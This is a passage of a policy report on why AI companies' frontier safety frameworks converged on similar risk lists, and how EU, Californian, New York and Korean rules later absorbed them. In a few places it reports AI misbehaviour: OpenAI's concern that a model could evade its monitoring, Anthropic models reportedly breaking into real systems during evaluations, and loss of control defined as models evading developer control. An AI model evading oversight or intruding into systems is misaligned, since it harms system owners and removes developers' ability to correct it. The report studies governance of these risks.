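| | Learning | Emulation | Expected regulation | Shared advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | After new evidence about a risk | After respected companies publish, or before a public comparison | Before legal deadlines | After contact with the advisers |
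| Wording | Fits the company's own models and products | Resembles the leading companies' | Resembles draft laws or official guidance | Resembles the advisers' publications |
| Reasons given | Studies, and accounts of how harm would happen | Industry practice | Legal duties | The advisers' research |
| Testing | Serious tests that can change the list | Few tests, or tests added later | Tests the law requires | The advisers' methods |
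| Later revisions | After new results | After leading companies revise theirs | After the law changes | After the advice changes |

The rush to publish around the Paris summit fits emulation better than learning, because new evidence about a risk is unlikely to have persuaded seven companies in the same month. But advisers, or companies preparing for regulation, could also have been working towards that date, so the other rows of the table are more useful for telling these explanations apart.

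### Do the frameworks explain their thresholds?

Commitment II asks companies to explain how they decided on their thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* judges that companies have mostly set them ad hoc, with limited justification. This describes the group fairly, but some companies explained much more than others.

In a passage that METR quotes, Google DeepMind says it identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets each threshold at the minimum capabilities the model would need to do so. Meta also starts from the outcomes it wants to prevent.

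OpenAI pairs each threshold with the harm it is meant to prevent. Its Critical biological threshold, for instance, concerns new agents as dangerous as those in the top class used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. OpenAI argues that these could kill millions of people and that society would have few defences. We would expect this kind of reasoning from a company that was learning about a risk.

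Companies tend to explain why a danger matters better than why they set a threshold at a particular point. OpenAI argues that very fast AI research could outpace its oversight. That is a reason to have a threshold, but it doesn't justify choosing a fivefold speedup over a threefold one.

OpenAI also acknowledges borrowing from its peers. It notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and it drew on Meta's framework for its criteria for choosing risks. OpenAI had published its framework before Meta did, and an early publisher would rarely borrow from a later one if companies copied only to resemble the leaders. OpenAI probably thought the criteria were useful, although citing another large company also makes a choice look less arbitrary.

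OpenAI's account of how it chooses categories could support any of the four explanations. It lists as sources internal research, academics and independent experts, industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, the US government, and "relevant legal and policy mandates". It also mentions updated frameworks from other companies. OpenAI doesn't say how much weight it gave each one.

### Did companies test for the risks they named?

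Testing for a risk is better evidence of motive than listing it, because testing costs money and can produce awkward results. METR describes three kinds of test that Anthropic ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic measured whether access to the model helped novices, whether the model could automate some of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how well it did on LAB-Bench, a public test of biology research skills. OpenAI found that o1-preview and o1-mini could help experts plan how to produce known biological threats, and rated both models "medium" risk. Meta also had its models assessed for biological risk.

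Seven of the twelve companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon) commit in their frameworks to trying to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. A company that skips this step may conclude that a model is harmless because it asked the wrong questions. All three companies that published before Seoul make the commitment, compared with four of the nine that published after. This suggests that the later companies were less concerned with finding out what their models could do, although a promise to test thoroughly is weaker evidence of that concern than actual testing.

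OpenAI and Magic reached similar lists in very different ways. For each of its main categories, OpenAI keeps a threat model, an account of who could cause harm and how, which a group of senior staff reviews and approves. Its work on cyber risk led OpenAI to reason that a model that could act on its own for long periods and get past the company's monitoring could undermine its ability to track every other risk. It therefore required safeguards against misaligned models before large-scale internal use, as well as against misuse by customers. The Hugging Face breach later showed that the concern was realistic.

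Magic wrote in its policy that its "current understanding suggests at least four threat models of concern", the same four risks as in Google DeepMind's first framework. Magic named these risks before it had worked out how to test for them. It gave "illustrative" capability levels for each and promised to develop detailed tests, with expert advice, before deploying frontier coding models.

That order doesn't prove that Magic was only trying to look responsible. A small company cannot repeat every study of biological weapons, and Magic may have read Google DeepMind's reasons and agreed with them, which would count as learning. OpenAI's tests are also limited evidence, because a test that a company runs after naming a risk shows that it took the risk seriously by then, but not why it put the risk on the list.

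Few companies committed to looking for dangers that were not already on the list. Stelling and colleagues found that most scored near zero for processes to identify unknown risks, and that frameworks focused on predefined categories such as CBRN and cyberattacks. If each company had investigated its own models without starting from a set list, we would expect a few more unusual entries. The similarity of the lists fits emulation or shared advisers better than independent learning, even among companies that tested carefully for the risks they named.

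### Meetings and shared advisers

Signatories had at least one organised opportunity to compare drafts. The AI Security Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, planned their conference for 21 and 22 November 2024 in the San Francisco Bay Area, eleven weeks before the Paris summit. They expected about 100 people and invited signatories to present "current or draft safety frameworks" for feedback.

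According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request, the invitations were aimed mainly at staff at the signatories who were working on the commitments. The department withheld individual names. Its *Response* (2024) to a follow-up request named the research bodies and public agencies on the organisers' list, including METR, RAND, the Frontier Model Forum, the US AI Safety Institute, the EU AI Office and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission's inclusion fits the organisers' interest in what AI companies could learn from other industries.

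The UK government (2024) described the event as a place to exchange ideas on best practice while developers refined their frameworks. The questions in the call for submissions included how evaluations might fail to identify risks, who should set thresholds, and whether thresholds should depend only on capabilities, which suggests an interest in learning. But a company could also attend just to see what its competitors were planning and avoid standing out. Because the EU AI Office was there, companies could also find out what a regulator might expect.

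Such a meeting most directly supports the shared-advisers explanation, because it put the companies' drafters in touch with the same specialists at the right time. But it doesn't show that the specialists chose the risks. The surviving records cover invitations and plans, but not who came or what anyone changed afterwards.

The same few organisations also worked on frameworks outside the conference. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* notes that its researchers had designed a rubric for assessing companies' frameworks, so one of the hosts had also helped to define what made a good framework. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* described the thresholds, evaluations and safeguards that a framework should contain. Besides publishing its template, METR offers in *Published company policies* to support developers that are working on a policy, though it describes its sample drafts as illustrative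 and not as recommendations.

The choice of adviser may matter too. G42 had help from METR and SaferAI and adopted two of the usual risks. Cohere, which took feedback from the Ada Lovelace Institute, rejected the usual list. But a company may pick advisers who already agree with it, and G42 left out automated AI research even though METR listed it as a common danger.

### Revisions after new evidence

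A company that is learning should change its framework when it finds that something doesn't work. Anthropic did this in October 2024. It found that its three-month testing schedule had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones and better methods, so it moved to six months. It also dropped its sixfold safety margin because it thought the science was too immature to support a precise figure.

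Naver, which had announced the same schedule four months earlier, kept it until July 2026. Three months may have worked well for Naver, but it seems to have taken the numbers from one leading developer without following the debate about whether they made sense.

OpenAI's response to its Astra model is the clearest case of test results leading to stronger safeguards. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI reported that it had concluded the night before that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities, based on evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments. By 18 August it had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Many other projects involving Astra or cyber research were waiting until they could meet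 a tougher security standard. OpenAI was also introducing alignment and security safeguards earlier in development.

Reputation may also have played a part. The Hugging Face breach had already brought OpenAI heavy scrutiny, although the company said its new measures were not simply a reaction to that. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a dispute over a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for its framework in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. If the team had gone, the company would have lost some of its ability to learn just as its models reached the highest threshold.

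OpenAI's decision to rewrite the framework is harder to interpret than the pauses, because a company that reaches its own limit might either strengthen its safeguards or move the limit. If the new version keeps the Critical cyber threshold where it was and specifies the safeguards a model like Astra needs, that would be good evidence of learning.

Companies can also learn from one another's accidents. Axios reports that after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic announced it had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations. If OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look, then Anthropic learned from a peer's experience without needing to copy its policy. Z.ai's delay in releasing GLM-5.3 suggests that a company can also respond to its own test results without a framework.

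Other revisions are harder to explain. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its main security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that its biological threat model depended on many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting around safeguards) than through theft. The argument is plausible, but the change also made the standard easier to meet.

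Anthropic's removal of cyber operations in February 2026 fits neither learning nor emulation well, because AI systems were getting better at hacking and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had cyber thresholds. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, notes that the new policy gave no reason for the change and suggests that Anthropic may have come to think these risks were unlikely to be catastrophic. Google DeepMind kept its cyber threshold when it revised its framework two months later, so it did not simply follow Anthropic.

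### Promises that depend on competitors

A company that adopts a costly safeguard may fall behind competitors that don't. Shipan and Volden would call this economic competition. In their study, they expected a city to be less likely to restrict smoking if it might lose business to neighbours without the same rule. Peers can therefore discourage a company from keeping an expensive practice, even if it would look bad without it.

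Anthropic's policy has allowed for this from the start, and Williams and Freund trace how the allowance grew. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If it did so, it would also put substantial effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

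OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as the overall level of risk doesn't rise. OpenAI could have taken this from Anthropic, but there is also a shared source in an earlier report by Holden Karnofsky, who later led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. The report recommended "escape clauses" of this kind and pointed readers to suggested wording from METR. Critics and defenders of the rewrite quoted that passage in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

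On 24 February 2026, Anthropic made competitors central to its policy. Until then, apart from the escape clause, it had promised safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. Anthropic now argued that society cares about the total risk from all developers. It said that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic called this a collective action problem, meaning that each company would be better off if all held back but may lose by holding back alone.

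Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It had promised security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model, and this became a recommendation. It also dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, and instead made some promises that depend on what its competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay a model if necessary? |
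|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk | Yes |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

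Suppose Anthropic has three competitors with equally capable models, two careful and one careless. Anthropic has no lead and cannot show that *all* its competitors have contained the risk, so neither promise to delay applies. One careless company can release Anthropic from the stronger promises, which is a serious weakness in a policy meant to encourage restraint.

The promise to match better safeguards works in the opposite direction. Anthropic has committed to trying to catch up if a competitor finds a cheaper way to stop people misusing a model. Williams and Freund think this promise could encourage a "race to the top" and hope other companies will copy it. Anthropic kept an appendix of commitments related to competitors in its July 2026 version.

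Karnofsky presented the rewrite as learning. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he pointed out that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Anthropic had also found that its earlier design gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Separating the risk assessment from the promise to act could make the assessment more honest.

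Critics in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, but that removing the promise to pause was a different kind of change. One said Anthropic had broken "a meaningful promise" on which people had based career decisions. A defender answered that a completely new kind of risk management was always likely to change dramatically.

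Anthropic did learn something about incentives from using its policy, and learning is the better explanation for its new reports on overall risk. But competition better explains why it dropped its promise to pause. No test had shown that its models were safer than it had thought. It changed its promises because it expected competitive pressure, though it acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

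Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, because many modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. The Future of Life Institute has since found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided their promises to pause. OpenAI added its competitor clause ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, so at least that change was not a response to it. OpenAI also paused work on Astra in 2026 despite having the clause, so a company with such a clause doesn't always use it.

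### How strong is each explanation?

The best argument for learning is that companies changed their lists in ways that neither their peers nor governments had encouraged. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI both demoted self-replication after reconsidering the threat. They also did the most to explain their choices. Learning is a less convincing explanation for companies that adopted a list first and planned their tests afterwards.

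The main argument for emulation is uncertainty. DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to copy one another when goals and methods are unclear, and few tasks are less clear than writing a policy for dangers that have not yet appeared. Copying a respected company was quick and easy to defend. This would explain Magic's four risks, Naver's numbers and the burst of publications before the Paris summit. No new signatory joined the twelve in the rest of 2025, which also fits Shipan and Volden's finding that imitation fades. But companies copying the leaders should have adopted their whole list, and five that named biological weapons left out automated AI research.

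Shared advisers could explain much of the similarity without any company caring what its competitors thought. METR, for example, advised both Anthropic and G42. But this explains how ideas spread more than why companies adopted them. Advisers usually persuade people with evidence and examples, so a company might be learning from METR's evidence or asking METR what the leading companies do and copying them.

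The evidence that expected regulation influenced the early authors is stronger than the dates alone suggest. Anthropic wanted its approach to be "exportable", and a defender of the 2026 rewrite wrote that the whole strategy had depended on such policies turning into regulation. These companies may have been trying to shape future laws as much as prepare for them. Williams and Freund think they succeeded, since lawmakers in the EU, California and New York built on the frameworks. But compliance was evidently not the only purpose of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, because OpenAI (2026) kept it as the basis for managing the most serious risks even after writing a separate document for the new laws. OpenAI explained that the older framework could use different definitions of catastrophe and go beyond the law.

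### A judgement by type of company

| Companies | Most likely explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Learning about the risks, with help from METR and some hope of shaping regulation | Fairly high |
| Google DeepMind | Learning about the risks, with procedures borrowed from others | Moderate |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, xAI | Emulation and the deadline for publishing at all; a mixture for the choice of risks | Moderate for publishing, low for the risks |
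| Magic | Emulation, or agreement with Google DeepMind's reasons | Low |
| G42 | Shared advisers | Moderate |
| Naver, first framework | Emulation | Moderate |

The large American companies that followed are the hardest to judge. Meta worked out its own scenarios and gave OpenAI ideas, so learning probably shaped its list more than it shaped NVIDIA's or xAI's. Microsoft and Amazon promised thorough testing but chose almost the same risks as the companies that wrote early frameworks. They may have reached that list through their own analysis, or adopted it first and analyzed the risks afterward.

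Cohere is missing from the table because it didn't adopt the common list. It is a small company, yet it published something quite different before the deadline, so the pressure to conform had limits. Shipan and Volden found that smaller cities were more prone to imitation, but Cohere's case shows that size alone doesn't determine whether a company imitates others.

Drafts would help most to settle these questions. If Microsoft's first draft already contained its final list, with reasons, before its staff compared notes with other companies, learning would look much more likely. If the list changed to match the leaders' lists after the November 2024 conference and the reasons were added later, that would point to emulation. A draft that closely followed METR's headings would support the explanation that companies shared advisers, and lawyers' comments about forthcoming rules would support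 the explanation that companies expected regulation.

Dated internal evaluations could show whether a company had worrying results before it listed a risk, or began testing for the risk only after listing it. Interviews with the people who wrote the frameworks could also help, particularly if researchers asked which risks the company had considered and rejected. Staff may remember their motives as better than they were, so their accounts would be most useful alongside drafts of the frameworks.

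## Has the list outlasted the summits, and what do laws now add?

Most of the list has outlasted the summits' focus on severe risks. The meetings in Paris and New Delhi concentrated on investment, adoption and access to AI, while the EU, California and New York wrote rules that cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Automated AI research is less prominent in those rules. California now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York will do the same from January 2027.

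### The summits after Seoul

Companies had promised their frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, but governments did not review them there. The closing statement noted the voluntary commitments from earlier summits without assessing whether companies had kept them. It also contained none of the shared thresholds that ministers had planned to work on after Seoul. The United States did not join the statement, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), and Vice President J.D. Vance spoke in Paris of "hand-wringing about safety".

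A year later in New Delhi, companies signed a different pledge, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes its two promises. The companies will publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their AI systems, to help researchers study the effects on jobs and productivity. They will also improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts, especially those of the Global South.

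Neither promise involves a framework, a threshold or a halt. The stated aim of testing in more languages is to make models more reliable and accessible, though it could also make them safer, since a filter that catches a dangerous request in English may miss it in another language. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed national security risks and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome.

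It is unclear how many companies signed both the Seoul and New Delhi commitments. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, named Indian developers such as Sarvam and Soket, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. Neither had signed at Seoul. He described the rest as "leading frontier AI companies", a group that probably includes some Seoul signatories.

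The governments' declaration at New Delhi had 88 endorsers when Nolan wrote, including the United States and China, compared with the 27 countries behind the Seoul ministerial statement. But the new text is non-binding and mostly about sharing AI's benefits. The programme still covered severe risks. Yoshua Bengio presented the *International AI Safety Report*, which discusses dangerous-capability thresholds. Brookings notes that the network of government safety institutes still meets. The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027.

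### The four risks in the European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Kennedys, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which the Commission describes as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts.

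In the code's safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, specify four risks that every developer following the chapter must assess:

- CBRN: enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier to design, acquire or use
- Loss of control: people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- Cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure
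- Harmful manipulation: enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions

The Seoul commitments let each company choose which risks to cover. Under the code, a company can add to these four risks but cannot drop any of them. It must also look for other systemic risks, and the examples to consider include discrimination, privacy and threats to democratic processes. Most company frameworks leave out these social harms.

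Manipulation is the code's main addition to the companies' usual list, since only two of the twelve published frameworks name it. The code treats AI that creates or improves other AI as one way people could lose control. It also lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that can lead to systemic risk, but does not give automated AI research its own heading.

The code is also stricter than the Seoul pledge about thresholds. Companies must define and justify measurable "tiers" of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. If they judge a model's risk unacceptable, they must add safeguards and assess it again.

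### Catastrophe in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, the risk must be that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

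- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

California's threshold is much lower than that of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An unsupervised cyberattack by an AI agent that caused $2 billion of damage would count as a catastrophe under California's law but not under OpenAI's framework.

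For cyberattacks, though, the law is narrower in another way, because its clause covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang closely directed a model throughout an attack that did $200 billion of damage, the attack would exceed both figures but would seem to fall outside the clause. Most company frameworks do cover help for human attackers. The bill did too in July 2025, when it referred to a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

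The law also settles part of the dispute over baselines. A developer can disregard information from its model only if it is publicly available in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". The developer therefore cannot excuse its model's instructions for a weapon on the grounds that a rival's chatbot gives similar ones. That argument is easier to make under Meta's 2025 framework, which considers what a model would "uniquely enable".

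New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same three kinds of conduct and the same figures. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amended version of 27 March 2026 closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

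### Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, but its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, does not list biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research or loss of control. The Act requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the science ministry, but it leaves them to decide which risks those are.

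Its other main category, "high-impact" AI, depends on the field of use, such as health care, hiring, lending or nuclear facilities. A nuclear plant's control software could qualify, but a chatbot would not qualify merely because it gave advice on building a nuclear weapon.

| Risk | EU code | California and New York | Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Only without meaningful human oversight | Not named |
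| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Automated AI research | Within loss of control | Not named | Not named |
| Manipulation | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| Minimum scale of harm | No figure | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | No figure |

All three lists that name risks include CBRN weapons and loss of control. Fewer companies list loss of control than biological weapons or cyberattacks, so the laws give it a more secure place than the voluntary frameworks did. The laws give automated AI research a less secure place than the frameworks did.

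### What companies must publish

| Rules | What the public sees | What regulators receive |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The unredacted framework, within five business days of its approval |
| SB 53 | The framework, reasons for any material change, and a report on each new model | Regular summaries of risks from internal use; serious incidents within 15 days |
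| RAISE Act | The same as in California | Much the same, but incidents within 72 hours, plus a statement of who owns the company |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | No safety framework for the largest models | Results of risk management |

In both states, only a "large frontier developer" needs a framework. That means a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using models inside the company. The company may make redactions to protect trade secrets and security.

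The EU gives its regulator more information than California does, but gives the public less. This helps explain how Mistral could sign the European code and still have no published framework. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the office of SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, presents public disclosure as the better route to accountability. Outsiders can compare published frameworks, but a regulator with the full text can check details that a company would not publish.

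The state laws also add the penalties that the Seoul pledge lacked. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a fine of up to $1 million for a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Bad publicity may matter more than these fines to a company with billions in revenue.

Verification is still weak. California's committee wanted annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues that enforcement will therefore depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The European code does require outside evaluators for most new models, unless a company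 has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

The state laws also do not require a company to keep its strictest promises. A company can remove a commitment to halt if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The companies that have weakened such promises could do so lawfully under these rules.

### Which companies signed the European code?

The European Commission (2025) keeps a public list of the code's signatories. In August 2025, the twenty Seoul signatories stood as follows.

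| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly declined | Meta |
| Not on the list | 01.AI, G42, Inflection AI, Magic, MiniMax, Naver, NVIDIA, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai |

Meta objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

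The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so a company can sign without assessing all four risks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Cohere, which had rejected catastrophic risks as too speculative for its own framework, could sign without changing its position if its models fell below the Act's threshold.

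### Documents written to comply

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for the new laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the same four risks as the European code and, like the code, puts self-improvement under loss of control. This list differs from the one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, most likely because of the law. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, prepared for SB 53, covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and sabotage by AI, which is closer to California's list.

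Having both a compliance document and a voluntary policy could weaken enforcement. California requires a company to follow its "frontier AI framework", and a company might argue that this means only the compliance document. Any stricter promise in the voluntary policy would then be harder to enforce. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk might still apply if the company falsely claimed to be keeping that promise.

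### Did lawmakers draw on the companies' frameworks?

In California, companies' voluntary commitments clearly shaped the law. In its findings, the legislature credits major developers with having "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but adds that not all of them report consistently or sufficiently. Wiener's office wrote that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments", naming Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

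The committee's July 2025 analysis shows this influence on one clause. The bill then required developers to describe their testing and safeguards, but not their thresholds. The committee called such thresholds "ubiquitous" and quoted a Google model card and an OpenAI system card that each compared a model with the company's own threshold. Wiener agreed to add thresholds to the bill, and the final law requires them. The committee also took a proposed revenue cut-off of $100 million from a transparency plan by Anthropic, though legislators later raised it to $500 million.

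New York's lawmakers repeated California's finding about voluntary frameworks almost word for word. Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, said that all the act does is "put those commitments into law", according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. He and his co-sponsor also argued in the New York State Senate's *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* that the European rules showed their bill could work.

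The evidence that the risk list itself came from the companies is weaker. Wiener introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. It already covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and serious crimes by models acting on their own. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks by then, so the frameworks that followed Seoul cannot have been the source of its list. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but SB 53 has much the same list.

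The committee also relied on research. For biological weapons, it cited the student exercise from Peppin and colleagues' review, in which chatbots helped students identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. It also cited an experiment in which a modified drug-discovery system generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents in six hours.

Europe's list has an older source too. Samwald and colleagues base it partly on "international approaches" and partly on recital 110 of the AI Act, a passage that explains the law's purpose. The recital mentions CBRN risks, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves or train other models. Much of its wording resembles the White House commitments of July 2023, and EU lawmakers had settled the recital's text before the Seoul summit.

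Companies had more influence on the code's procedures. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mentions workshops where developers could comment. The final code defines "best practice" as whatever developers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk, so future company practice can raise or lower part of the standard. Specialists who had advised companies were now also advising regulators. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, which had co-hosted the November 2024 conference on frameworks, was one of the vice-chairs who helped write the code.

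None of California's findings names the Seoul pledge. The code's sequence of setting tiers, planning safeguards and proceeding only if the risk is acceptable matches commitments II to IV, but its drafters could have taken it from the earlier British guidance or the companies' frameworks.

### Reading frameworks written since 2025

The new rules make later frameworks poor evidence about the Seoul pledge, because a company that publishes or revises one may be keeping its promise, obeying a law or preparing for a future one. All twelve first frameworks appeared before the European code was final, but even these could have been written with the code in mind, since its second draft came out in December 2024, two months before the Paris deadline.

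METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a legal list can enter a company's framework. The template draws mainly on the European code, and its November version marks which passages come from the code and which from SB 53. A developer that adopted it would always assess the code's four risks, including manipulation, which METR's earlier comparison had not counted among the most common. METR says the template does not represent its recommendations "absent regulatory requirements".

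The timing of some revisions is also consistent with companies responding to laws. Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" in September 2025, two months after the publication of the code, which Google had signed and which lists a risk by that name. Meta added loss of control in 2026, when California's law already covered models that evade control. Naver centered its 2026 revision on the Korean law's concept of high-impact AI.

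Law does not explain every change. In February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped cyber operations from its main policy, having studied the risk without setting a threshold for it. OpenAI still leaves manipulation out of its *Preparedness Framework*. Each company covers the risk it left out in its compliance documents, so counting both kinds of document together could make a legal duty look like a company's own judgement. Exact wording can help to tell them apart. If a framework defines catastrophe as harm to more than 50 people, that number almost certainly comes from California's law, but the idea of listing biological weapons could have come from almost anywhere.
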